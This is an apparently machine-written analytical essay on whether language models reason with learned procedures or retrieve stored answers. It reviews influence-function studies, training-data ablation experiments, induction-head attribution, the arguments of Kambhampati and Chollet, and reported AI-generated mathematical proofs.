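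Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test. For each query, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training examples and used the difference between one method's two scores to predict which example another method ranked higher. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Predictions were consistently more than 75 percent accurate only within a family. Across families, only methods based on shared words and methods based on text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy. Within the gradient family, methods that ignore the Hessian and one that uses it predicted each other well, although the correlation between their rankings was negligible. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of pairs of examples while disagreeing on the overall ranking.

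A less comfortable explanation is that correcting for the Hessian may have roughly reversed the ranking for some queries or models, turning helpful examples into harmful ones. Their prediction formula has one adjustable weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking counts as perfectly predictable. If the accuracy for one query is 75 percent, then about three-quarters of the pairs are in the same order under both methods, or about three-quarters are in the opposite order. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is then about 0.5 or −0.5. At that accuracy, the average correlation can be near zero only if it is positive in some cases and negative in others. A reversal would also fit the finding by Luo and colleagues that the sign of a score was a poor guide to an example's effect.

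The agreement also depends on the type of data. On a broad mixture of instruction-following examples, two of the gradient methods, one of which used the Hessian, predicted each other's order only 56 percent of the time, 11 to 20 percentage points less than on more specialised data. Schoenegger and Roth did not test a pretraining set, which is much more varied than any of these.

### What carries over to reasoning

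None of these controlled tests covers the kind of question that the Command R study is about. DROP comes closest because some of its questions need arithmetic, but the researchers removed examples of the same task and did not compare documents that explain a procedure with documents that contain the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on particular sentences because their design requires removing every training example that has the property. That is feasible for reflexive pronouns but hardly possible for subtraction, which appears in recipes, sports reports, program code and writing about shops. The small arithmetic models in *MathaMAGICal* are a partial exception. Their influence estimates predicted the effect of removing data, but those estimates followed every step of training, which nobody could do for Command R.

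The tests suggest that, in the evidence on reasoning, averages over many documents deserve more trust than single highly ranked documents, because random errors in the scores tend to cancel out. If only three of the ten highest-ranked sentences have the property that a researcher knows to be responsible, a single highly ranked document, such as the JavaScript function or the order-of-operations worksheet, is weak evidence by itself. In the grammar test, sentences with the responsible property had a higher average score than other sentences in the large majority of comparisons, including many where most of the top ten lacked it. Reflexive pronouns were among the exceptions, even with K-FAC.

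The correlations between questions, which use all 5 million scores, and the counts of sources among thousands of top documents are more reliable than any single example. Random noise would lower the correlation between two slope questions, so it can't explain the high correlations found. The search for step answers is less reliable than these measures but more reliable than a single example. Each hit or miss depends on the rank of a few documents, but the comparison between 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions averages over many hits and misses.

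Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the scores share, however. If documents laid out like the completion score too high, they will do so for every slope question, and their average will be too high as well. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting the score for an incorrect sentence from the score for a correct one that was otherwise identical. This made a large difference for reflexives and for words that need a negative, where ranking by the correct sentence alone would have been misleading.

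Ruis and colleagues scored each completion on its own, but for arithmetic, researchers could compare two completions instead. For (7 - 4) * 7, they could subtract a document's influence on a completion that says 7 - 4 = 2 from its influence on one that says 7 - 4 = 3. The wording and line breaks would be the same in both, so their effect on the scores would largely cancel out. The top-ranked documents would then be those that push the model towards 3 rather than 2, either because they contain that calculation or because they teach subtraction, and researchers could count each kind.

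## What do experiments that alter the training data show?

An influence score predicts how a change in the training data would affect the model. Researchers can also make the change and train the model, or compare counts of what the data contains with what the model gets right. In several such experiments, models improved after training on text with wrong answers, or on text without the answers to the test questions, which is hard to explain if they only recall answers. But these experiments used small models or changed only the fine-tuning data. Nobody appears to have removed a method from a large model's pretraining data and retrained the model.

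### Common and rare numbers

Evidence for recall comes mainly from counting how often terms appear in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public text collection GPT-J was trained on. The paper compared accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the common numbers than on the rare ones. For addition, it got 88 percent right and the gap was 17 points.

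The gap for multiplication grew to 90 points when the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appeared close to the answer, as one would expect if GPT-J remembered products. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, and 20 times 30 is easier than 23 times 37 even when multiplying by a method. The researchers make no causal claim. The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared when the rule was very simple. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and GPT-J got 99.6 percent of these questions right with eight examples.

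Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted how often phrases from a question and its answer occur in the same document in public training data. For trivia questions, models gave higher probabilities to answers whose phrases occurred together more often, with rank correlations above 0.35. For GSM8K word problems, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation. This resembles the contrast between facts and reasoning in the Command R study, but the Pythia models they mainly used got fewer than 5 percent of the GSM8K problems right. We therefore can't learn much from these models' probabilities about how a model that can solve such problems does it.

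*Benford's Curse* (2025) found that small digits are much more common than large ones in the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model. This fits Benford's law, which says that small leading digits outnumber large ones in many real-world collections of numbers. When models get a calculation wrong, their first wrong digit is skewed toward small digits even more strongly than the data, and disabling the neurons involved corrected some of the errors. Frequency can therefore distort a calculation without supplying its answer, so a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers isn't enough to show that a model looks answers up.

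Exact matches are a more direct sign that recall is possible. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched a model family's public post-training data, including its fine-tuning examples, for the equations used in its test. The test had 98 different equations at each of three lengths.

| Length of the numbers | Test equations found in the post-training data |
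|---|---|
| Two digits | 76 of 98 |
| Four digits | 1 of 98 |
| Six digits | 0 of 98 |

This makes it more plausible that the Command R models were trained on some of their step answers during fine-tuning, which Ruis and colleagues did not search. The slope questions, for example, mostly involve subtracting two-digit numbers. Only one of the longer equations appeared in this data, so the models are unlikely to have recalled many of those answers from it. However, the search didn't cover pretraining.

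### Removing or corrupting the answers

If models depend on stored answers, removing those answers from the training data should hurt their performance. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) tests this on two small models, GPT-2 and FlanT5-Base. Fine-tuning them on computer-generated arithmetic before GSM8K improved their results. When the researchers deleted every arithmetic example containing a calculation that appears in the GSM8K test and repeated the training, the results were largely the same, so the gains didn't come from memorising those calculations.

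The researchers made an exception for single-digit calculations, which they expect a model to memorise. Both steps of (7 - 4) * 7 are single-digit calculations. The experiment therefore shows that small models can learn to do calculations they have not seen, but it doesn't show how they handle the simple ones on which the Command R evidence mostly rests.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, on 4,618 long solutions that another model wrote for mathematical problems. In separate runs, they altered the solutions in different ways but left the problems unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

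| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70 percent of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 49.5% |

With 70 percent of the digits replaced, a line such as 7 - 4 = 3 would stay unchanged only about 5 percent of the time. The model still kept more than half of the improvement, so the improvement can't have come mainly from the step answers in these solutions. Shuffling the steps left each calculation intact but eliminated the improvement.

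This is good evidence about what fine-tuning adds, and it supports Ruis and colleagues' assumption that fine-tuning mostly improves abilities a model already has. It is much weaker evidence about where the model's arithmetic ability comes from. The original model already got more than half of the questions right, so it could learn to organise a long solution while still doing the sums as before, whether by recall or by a method.

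### Choosing reasoning examples by influence

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to decide which fine-tuning data to change. It scored each example by its effect on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers, using EK-FAC on the feed-forward weights, as the two main studies did. For both mathematics and programming, examples from the same subject had the most influence on answers, but many examples from the other subject also scored high. Mathematics and programming problems rarely share answers, so the influence between subjects is consistent with a shared method, although it is also consistent with a shared style of writing.

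The scores also depended on difficulty. In a set of 17,000 long solutions, hard problems of both kinds helped most with mathematics, while easy programming problems helped most with programming. Kou and colleagues therefore replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones, and hard programming problems with easy ones, without changing the size of the set. They also tried the opposite replacements. The benchmarks in the table are two years of AIME (a difficult school competition), the 500 problems of MATH500, and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

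| Model and fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original mix | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| 7B, harder maths and easier code | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| 7B, easier maths and harder code | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| 14B, original mix | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| 14B, harder maths and easier code | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
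| 14B, easier maths and harder code | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

The headline result is that the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 doubled, but the test has only 30 questions, so this means six correct answers instead of three. Kou and colleagues describe the opposite mix as the worst, which is true for MATH500 and LiveCodeBench. On AIME, however, it always did at least as well as the original mix, and for the 14B model in 2025 it matched the recommended one. The larger benchmarks give better evidence that the recommended mix is better than the opposite one, but on them it improves on the original data by at most 1.5 points.

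Kou and colleagues also scored parts of each solution. Sentences that try another approach after reaching the correct answer had a positive influence, although earlier researchers had considered them wasteful. When Kou and colleagues cut these passages from the training data and fine-tuned the 7B model again, its accuracy fell from 77.2 to 73.8 percent on MATH500 and from 33.8 to 32.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, which is the direction the scores had predicted. Li and colleagues saw a similar loss of 2.6 points on MATH500 when they removed phrases such as "wait", but they treat it as minor, while Kou and colleagues treat theirs as significant.

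The most influential single tokens in mathematical solutions included connecting words such as "However" and "Therefore", and those in programming solutions were mostly markers of syntax and layout. Stock openings such as "Okay, so I" also scored high. We would expect this pattern if influence scores largely reflect how a solution is worded, and it makes the scores a poor guide to where the arithmetic came from.

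A successful change to the training data also doesn't prove the explanation behind it, as Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. Harder problems may help because they demonstrate longer chains of reasoning, as Kou and colleagues suggest, or because their solutions contain more text to learn from.

### Practising algorithms before reading text

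Training a model on data that contains only a method separates methods from answers more cleanly. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, reversing it, removing duplicates or producing balanced brackets, and then continued with ordinary training. "Procedural" has a narrower meaning here than in Ruis and colleagues' work, because these sequences show an algorithm's results without formulas or explanations.

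The first tests used tiny two-layer models and ten random seeds per experiment. One task gave the model 30 labels, each paired with a value, and asked for the value of one label. Accuracy rose from 10 to 98 percent if the model had first been trained on balanced brackets. To close brackets correctly, a model has to look back for the one that is still open, which may be why this training helped. The benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the bracket sequences, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern.

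Training on one algorithm could also lower accuracy on other tasks. The table gives accuracy on four tasks. In reversed addition, the digits run from last to first, so a model can carry as it writes.

| First stage of training | Finding a value | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
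| Removing duplicates, keeping only the attention layers | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Cellular automaton (a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule) | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |

For the third row, Jiang and colleagues kept the trained attention layers and reset the feed-forward layers to random values. Most of the useful skill was evidently in the attention layers, and what the feed-forward layers had learned interfered with it. For reversed addition, the feed-forward layers mattered more.

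The benefits carried over to ordinary training data. After practice on as few as 2.1 million tokens, a model reached the same loss on web text with 55 percent of the usual data, and on programming code with 67 percent. For mathematical text, it needed 86 percent of the usual data after about 10 million practice tokens. Jiang and colleagues reset the token embeddings before training on ordinary data, so the models kept nothing they had learned about particular symbols. The practice data also contained no answers, so what transferred must have been something more general, such as ways of comparing, copying or tracking items in a sequence.

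The experiments show that models can learn reusable operations from examples and that these operations help with later learning, but not that ordinary models learn mathematics this way. The saving was smallest for mathematical text. The largest models had 1.3 billion weights and trained on about 10 billion tokens.

Jiang and colleagues found the transferable skill for pure code in the attention layers, and for informal mathematics in both the attention and feed-forward layers, whereas the main influence studies scored documents using the feed-forward weights. Early practice amounting to 0.3 percent of the web-text data replaced almost half of the later text. Influence scores computed at the end of training may be low for text that had this kind of effect at the start.

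### Tracing an internal component to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which training documents formed a particular part of the network, rather than which ones influenced an answer. They studied induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text has mentioned Zorald Pfaff and the word "Zorald" comes up again, an induction head makes "Pfaff" more likely. Induction heads are one of the clearest known cases of a general procedure inside a language model because they work even for names and strings the model never saw in training.

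The method uses f in the influence formula to measure how strongly the component behaves like an induction head, instead of the log-probability of an answer, and the calculation covers only that component's weights. Chen and colleagues applied it to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, during the stage of training when induction heads form. They then repeated that stage, either duplicating the highest-scoring documents (at most 10 percent of the total) or blocking them from changing the weights. Duplicating them made the heads form sooner, and blocking them delayed or weakened the heads. Doing the same to random documents had little effect.

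These documents included XML files, LaTeX source, database entries and a meaningless string that repeats the letters "Aczg". Few readers would have guessed that they teach a model anything, but they all contain repetition, which rewards a model for copying. Reading the top documents is therefore a less reliable way to judge influence, because text that teaches a procedure need not explain or even resemble it. Some of the irrelevant-looking documents in the Command R rankings could be of this kind, though others are probably noise.

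Chen and colleagues also found that no small set of documents is essential for the heads to form. The heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers duplicated or blocked the influential documents. The heads also developed when the researchers blocked a random 95 percent of the documents in the window. The procedure seems to come from the training data as a whole, while the influential documents change how quickly it forms. This matches the prediction that a learned method depends a little on each of many documents.

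Copying a pattern is much simpler than solving an equation, and nobody has yet done the same for a component that performs arithmetic. Chen and colleagues applied their scoring to models with up to 7 billion weights, but there they only inspected the top documents, without retraining.

### Removing a method from pretraining

In a small experiment, *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) came closest to removing arithmetic from pretraining. They trained a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on web text from which they had removed mathematical symbols and all written digits except those in common dates and times. They turned most numbers into words, so "50$" became "fifty dollars", and dropped any text that still contained symbols, which left 45 percent of the documents. They then taught the model sums such as 4+9-8+8=13, leaving out every problem that contained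 zero or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 appeared only in answers such as 10.

The model pretrained on filtered text learned these sums but failed on problems with zero, such as 3-3=0, as did a model pretrained on unfiltered text and one with no pretraining. Adding 64 examples with zero to the 10,000 training problems raised the filtered model's accuracy on such problems above 60 percent, and 1,024 examples raised it above 90 percent. The filtered model needed about half as many examples as the model with no pretraining. General language experience therefore helped with arithmetic, although the filtered text still contained number words, which may account for some of the help.

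Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The model coped best when the missing digit was a middle one, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. It can't have recalled the answers to problems with a missing digit, since it had never seen those problems. But a complete method for adding and subtracting would work for every digit. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a missing digit from its neighbours, and 4 and 5 have more neighbours than 0 and 9. If so, it has learned something between a table of answers and a general rule.

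This experiment would be hard to scale up. Filtering out symbols removed more than half of Zeng and colleagues' documents. Doing the same for a large model would remove most of the mathematics, science and code from its training data, so any drop in its reasoning could have many causes. Removing only the documents that teach one method, such as calculating slopes, would be more precise, but if methods behave like induction heads, the model might still learn that method from the remaining data.

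Deleting whole documents is also imprecise. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the documents that EK-FAC scored as most responsible. Removing the top 10 percent reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by a third but worsened the model's perplexity by 21 percent. Suppressing selected tokens during training instead, about 2 percent of the total, cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. An experiment on reasoning could similarly block learning from only the line that contains the answer to a step.

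Researchers could avoid having to find every training document that teaches an operation by inventing a new one. They could define a new symbol with its own rule, then add worked examples to one model's pretraining data, answers without working to another's, and both to a third's. Since the symbol would appear nowhere else, they would know exactly which examples of it each model had seen. They could then test every model on problems whose answers were in the data and on problems whose answers were not, and check whether they can use influence scores to identify the documents that made the difference.

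## If procedures are learned from examples, is using them still retrieval?

Even if the Command R models solve slope questions with a method they learned from lessons, code and worked examples, someone who holds the retrieval view can still argue that the models retrieve the method instead of the answer. On this view, training condenses many worked examples into a procedure, and the model fills in the new numbers for each question. This is consistent with the low influence ranks of documents that contain the answers to intermediate steps, and it predicts the high ranks of slope lessons.

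### The reply from those who hold it

Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning a model on planning problems and their solutions moves the task from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) to fast, automatic thinking (System 1). The model's guesses may improve, but they still come from memory, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model can plan.

In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) apply the same argument to models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write several solutions to each problem, checked the final answers automatically, and trained it to make the successful solutions more likely. On this account, training gradually builds the results of those checks into the model's first guesses, which they call "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". Training takes many rounds because a model trained on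 problems of one size, such as multiplications with a certain number of digits, quickly gets worse at larger ones. The model must also get at least one of its attempts right, or there is no successful solution to reinforce.

The AI researcher François Chollet comes closest to saying that models retrieve procedures. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, he compares a language model to a database that stores programs as well as facts. Part of the prompt selects a program and the rest is its input. If a user asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, "rewrite this in the style of" selects the program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different prompt selects a slightly different program, which may work better or worse. Chollet presents this as one useful mental model among several.

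Chollet's account explains much of the influence evidence. If a model uses one program for every slope question, the documents that strengthen that program will influence all slope questions alike, and lessons with other numbers will rank above isolated sums. Small changes in layout would select neighbouring programs, which could explain why such changes lower the correlations. The main findings of the Command R study therefore fit this account about as well as they fit the claim that models reason from procedural knowledge.

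### Three claims under one word

People who call learned methods "retrieval" may be making any of three claims, and influence scores bear on them very differently.

| Claim | What would count against it | What influence scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model got its ability from training data | Nothing, because this is true of any learner | Nothing, because the method assumes it |
| The model holds a separate template for each kind of task | Evidence that what it learned from one task or notation helps with another | A good deal, because they compare one document's influence on many questions |
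| The model succeeds only near what it has seen | Success on problems larger or stranger than any in its training data | Very little, because the scores explain given completions and don't show where success would end |

A template here means a fixed series of steps and phrases with gaps for the numbers. The Command R study tests this claim most directly, through its comparisons within and between tasks. It hardly tests whether the models can succeed far from their training examples, because Ruis and colleagues chose tasks the models could already do and kept the numbers small. To test that, researchers would need questions on which the retrieval view predicts failure, and would have to search the training data to find how far each question is from the nearest example.

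### What favours templates

Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence others, but documents' influence scores for slope questions did not correlate with their scores for arithmetic questions. This is some evidence that the model learned separate templates, since a model with one general way of subtracting might be expected to rely on the same documents for both tasks. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the scores may mostly reflect the choice of wording. If they do, and the model already predicts small sums with near certainty, it could subtract the same way in both tasks even though different documents influenced each.

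The linear equations are better evidence, because the 35B model solved them reliably only when the unknown was called x, as it is in most school exercises. The tasks were also simple and common, and a pretraining set contains many solved exercises from which a model could form a template, so we can't learn from them what the model does when it has no familiar exercise to follow. Word order also gives the reply some support, since what a model learns from one order hardly transfers to the reverse, but Grosse and colleagues showed this only for facts and translations.

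There is also direct evidence that a model can learn the form of a procedure without carrying it out properly. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam examined Searchformer, a model trained to imitate the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. A* keeps a list of places still to explore. Searchformer's written working looked right, but the model sometimes removed places that were not on the list, or worked out one route and gave another as its answer. A significant fraction of this working broke the algorithm's rules, although some of it still ended in the right answer. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the errors.

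### What tells against them

New numbers are the simplest problem for the template claim. With whole coordinates from 0 to 100, there are about 8.7 million slope questions with whole-number answers. A model could have seen only a small fraction of them, so it must break each question down. A template helps with part of this, because the model only has to copy the coordinates from the prompt into the formula. But the slope template doesn't contain the fact that 19 - 62 = -43, so the model must recall that result or work it out.

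The model could in principle recall the arithmetic. With these coordinates, the formula requires only 10,201 different subtractions and 2,128 different exact divisions, and a model with 7 billion weights has room for a table of that size. But it would have had to learn the entries somewhere, and Ruis and colleagues found very few of them in the documents they searched. If the model instead works out the subtraction, it has an operation that applies to numbers in general, or at least to numbers in this range. Anyone who still calls the result a template has then accepted most of the opposing view.

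Three other findings suggest that what models learn can cross a change of surface form:

- In the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, English documents influenced the same completions in Korean and Turkish.
- A Java program with ordinary variable names ranked high for a Python program whose names gave no clue to its purpose.
- A JavaScript function for the slope ranked high for Command R answers written in prose.

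None of these findings is decisive. Neither query in the translation test involved a method, so the test shows only that meaning carries over between languages. The Java program is a single document, and single high ranks are unreliable. The JavaScript function contains (y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1), which is almost the same as the formula in a mathematics textbook, so the code and the prose are more alike than they might seem. A function that found the slope without a recognisable formula would be stronger evidence if it ranked high. Together, the findings are still evidence against templates that consist only of fixed wording.

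### People learn methods from examples too

Most children learn to subtract by watching a teacher do it and then practising with other numbers. If a model that learns a procedure this way is only retrieving when it uses it, then so are children when they subtract. Kambhampati accepts part of the comparison, noting that it is hard to tell whether a system "or a human, for that matter" is solving a problem from scratch or remembering it. But Kambhampati doesn't count finding a shortcut by spotting a pattern as reasoning unless one can also establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct.

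Requiring a planning system to justify its method is reasonable if somebody intends to rely on it, but influence functions concern where the method came from. This standard also excludes much of what people ordinarily count as working something out. Many adults can find the slope of a line, but far fewer could prove that the formula gives the same result for any two points on it.

Other writers accept the word "retrieval" for both. In the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis" that works by formula. Shalizi adds that much of human culture is formulaic too, "and that is OK". The talk cites Grosse and colleagues as evidence of retrieval, with an example that Shalizi traces to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. It quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who counted "chains of reasoning" among the shared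 habits that one generation can pass to the next. Shalizi sees language models as mechanising this kind of tradition.

Shalizi's position is coherent, but it removes the contrast between retrieval and reasoning that made the retrieval view interesting. If any method learned from examples counts as retrieval, then no ranking of documents could contradict the view, and neither could a model that solved every problem it was given. Calling a model's methods retrieval would then describe how learning works in general, but it wouldn't help predict where models fail.

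Chollet avoids this problem by claiming a real difference between models and people. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write that current AI systems' reasoning depends on how well their knowledge covers a subject, and that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. That claim could be false, and testing it means comparing how models and people perform on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

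### What the retrieval view must predict

A testable retrieval view has to rule out some results in advance. It should predict that accuracy falls as problems get larger than those in the training data, even when the steps stay the same. It should also predict lower accuracy when the wording changes but the logic doesn't, and when equally difficult problems have rarer content. Its defenders also have to define beforehand what counts as "near" the training data. Otherwise, they can describe any success as retrieval from an example that turned out to be close enough.

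The renamed planning problems come close to this kind of test. Each model in the table attempted 600 Blocks World problems, then the same 600 with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582 | 256 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

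The three standard models lost almost all their successes, as the retrieval view predicts. The two reasoning models kept roughly half of theirs, so they had learned something about the problems that didn't depend on the names, although the names still mattered a great deal. The reasoning models also struggled with larger problems that used the original names, and when a problem had no solution they often produced an impossible plan and defended it. The models tested were released between 2023 and early 2025. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam left open whether such models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. The table also doesn't show how much people's accuracy would drop if the actions had meaningless names.

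Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark tests adaptation to new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them requires only basic ideas such as objects and counting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), standard models work by a "memorize, fetch, apply" routine that can reach any level of skill with suitable training data but can't adapt to novelty. GPT-3 scored 0 percent and GPT-4o 5 percent, which fits this account.

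OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. The organisation concluded that o3 could recombine what it had learned into a new program for each puzzle, probably by searching through possible chains of reasoning. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format. Even so, the "memorize, fetch, apply" account had ruled out such a result, and its defenders responded by saying that o3 was a different kind of system.

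Chollet and colleagues have since revised the limit, arguing in their January 2026 report that AI systems can reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining data covers it well enough and something can check the answers. This is a weaker claim than "memorize, fetch, apply", but a model's success in a field that its training data hardly covers would still refute it.

Researchers could run a similar test by changing the training data. If models fill in templates, removing the worked examples most like the test questions should ruin performance, even if general explanations of the method remain. Ruis and colleagues instead conclude from their results that pretraining data need not cover every case within a task as long as it shows the procedure. The experiment with an invented operation could distinguish between these views if some test problems were longer than any example in the data.

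### What Ruis and colleagues claim for their result

The title and abstract of the Command R study make stronger claims than its discussion. According to the title, procedural knowledge drives reasoning in large language models generally. In the discussion, Ruis and colleagues say only that "in principle, it appears possible" for models to reason by combining information from documents that show related procedures. They describe their results as evidence, not proof, and leave other kinds of reasoning, such as inferring a rule from examples, to future work.

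The researchers explicitly don't claim that contamination is no longer a problem or that models reason robustly. They think memorised answers probably raise scores on a contaminated benchmark while making the model's reasoning less robust in general. So the study's results are compatible with a model that uses a procedure to find slopes but recalls the answer to a well-known puzzle.

They conclude that the retrieval hypothesis is "not always true". If retrieval means recalling stored answers, that is enough to contradict Kambhampati's general description of standard models, but it doesn't show how often models reason without such recall. Laura Ruis had expected that the project might uncover a "less interpretable" form of retrieval, which a search for written answers would not detect.

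Ruis and colleagues also point out that many researchers have inferred retrieval from brittle performance without looking at the pretraining data. Brittleness alone can't support that inference, because a method learned from examples can be brittle too. A model might have learned to solve equations in x well and equations in y badly without having stored the answers to either. In their plain-language account, they add that models without tools clearly don't do formal reasoning, in the sense of applying programs to variables, and that the models' reasoning still depends on pretraining statistics. Chollet similarly says that the programs in a language model are not the step-by-step symbolic kind that a computer runs. The two sides nearly agree on what the Command R models do with a slope question and differ mainly over whether to call it retrieval.

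### A proof that nobody had written

Some results from 2026 are much further from the training data than slopes are. One concerns matrix multiplication, the standard way of combining two tables of numbers. Its exponent measures how quickly the number of arithmetic operations must grow with the size of the tables. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that researchers had lowered the best known value from 3 to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many of them expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4.

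A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have answered 2. By November, though, 9/4 was no longer a surprise, because in early October OpenAI had published a method that reaches it. Several mathematicians had since proved that result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) had written an account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. But in November the model could not have memorised the proof that no method does better. That proof is 111 pages long and works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than companion papers had proved possible.

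For the system that produced this proof, the claim that language models can only piece together stored answers is false. Broader versions of the retrieval view are easier to defend. The proof draws on established ideas, including sorting networks, so a defender could say that the system retrieved the techniques and combined them. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, an expert's response to another OpenAI proof, about games whose players share quantum entanglement, lends this some support. In it, Yuen notes that the proof starts where Yuen's own paper left off and gets further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably already knew collectively, which is also how human mathematicians often make progress.

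Mathematics also meets both conditions that Chollet and colleagues set, because its literature is enormous and a computer can check a formal proof. They expected AI systems to produce new knowledge in such fields, so the matrix result doesn't refute the claim that reasoning depends on knowledge coverage. A comparable discovery in a field with little written material would be harder to reconcile with that claim.

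The proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers an earlier set of proofs, that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs but that the AI system generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If a system makes many attempts and a checker keeps the one that works, Kambhampati could credit the system and checker together and still regard each attempt as approximate retrieval. The explanations published with the proofs may not settle this either. Yuen found the reasoning document for the quantum result "interesting but opaque", because the key idea appears through a leap of intuition.

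Researchers would need the model's weights and training data to trace such a proof to its sources. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal frontier model, and Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists that model as unreleased. The Command R results can't substitute for that analysis because they come from much weaker models answering school exercises.
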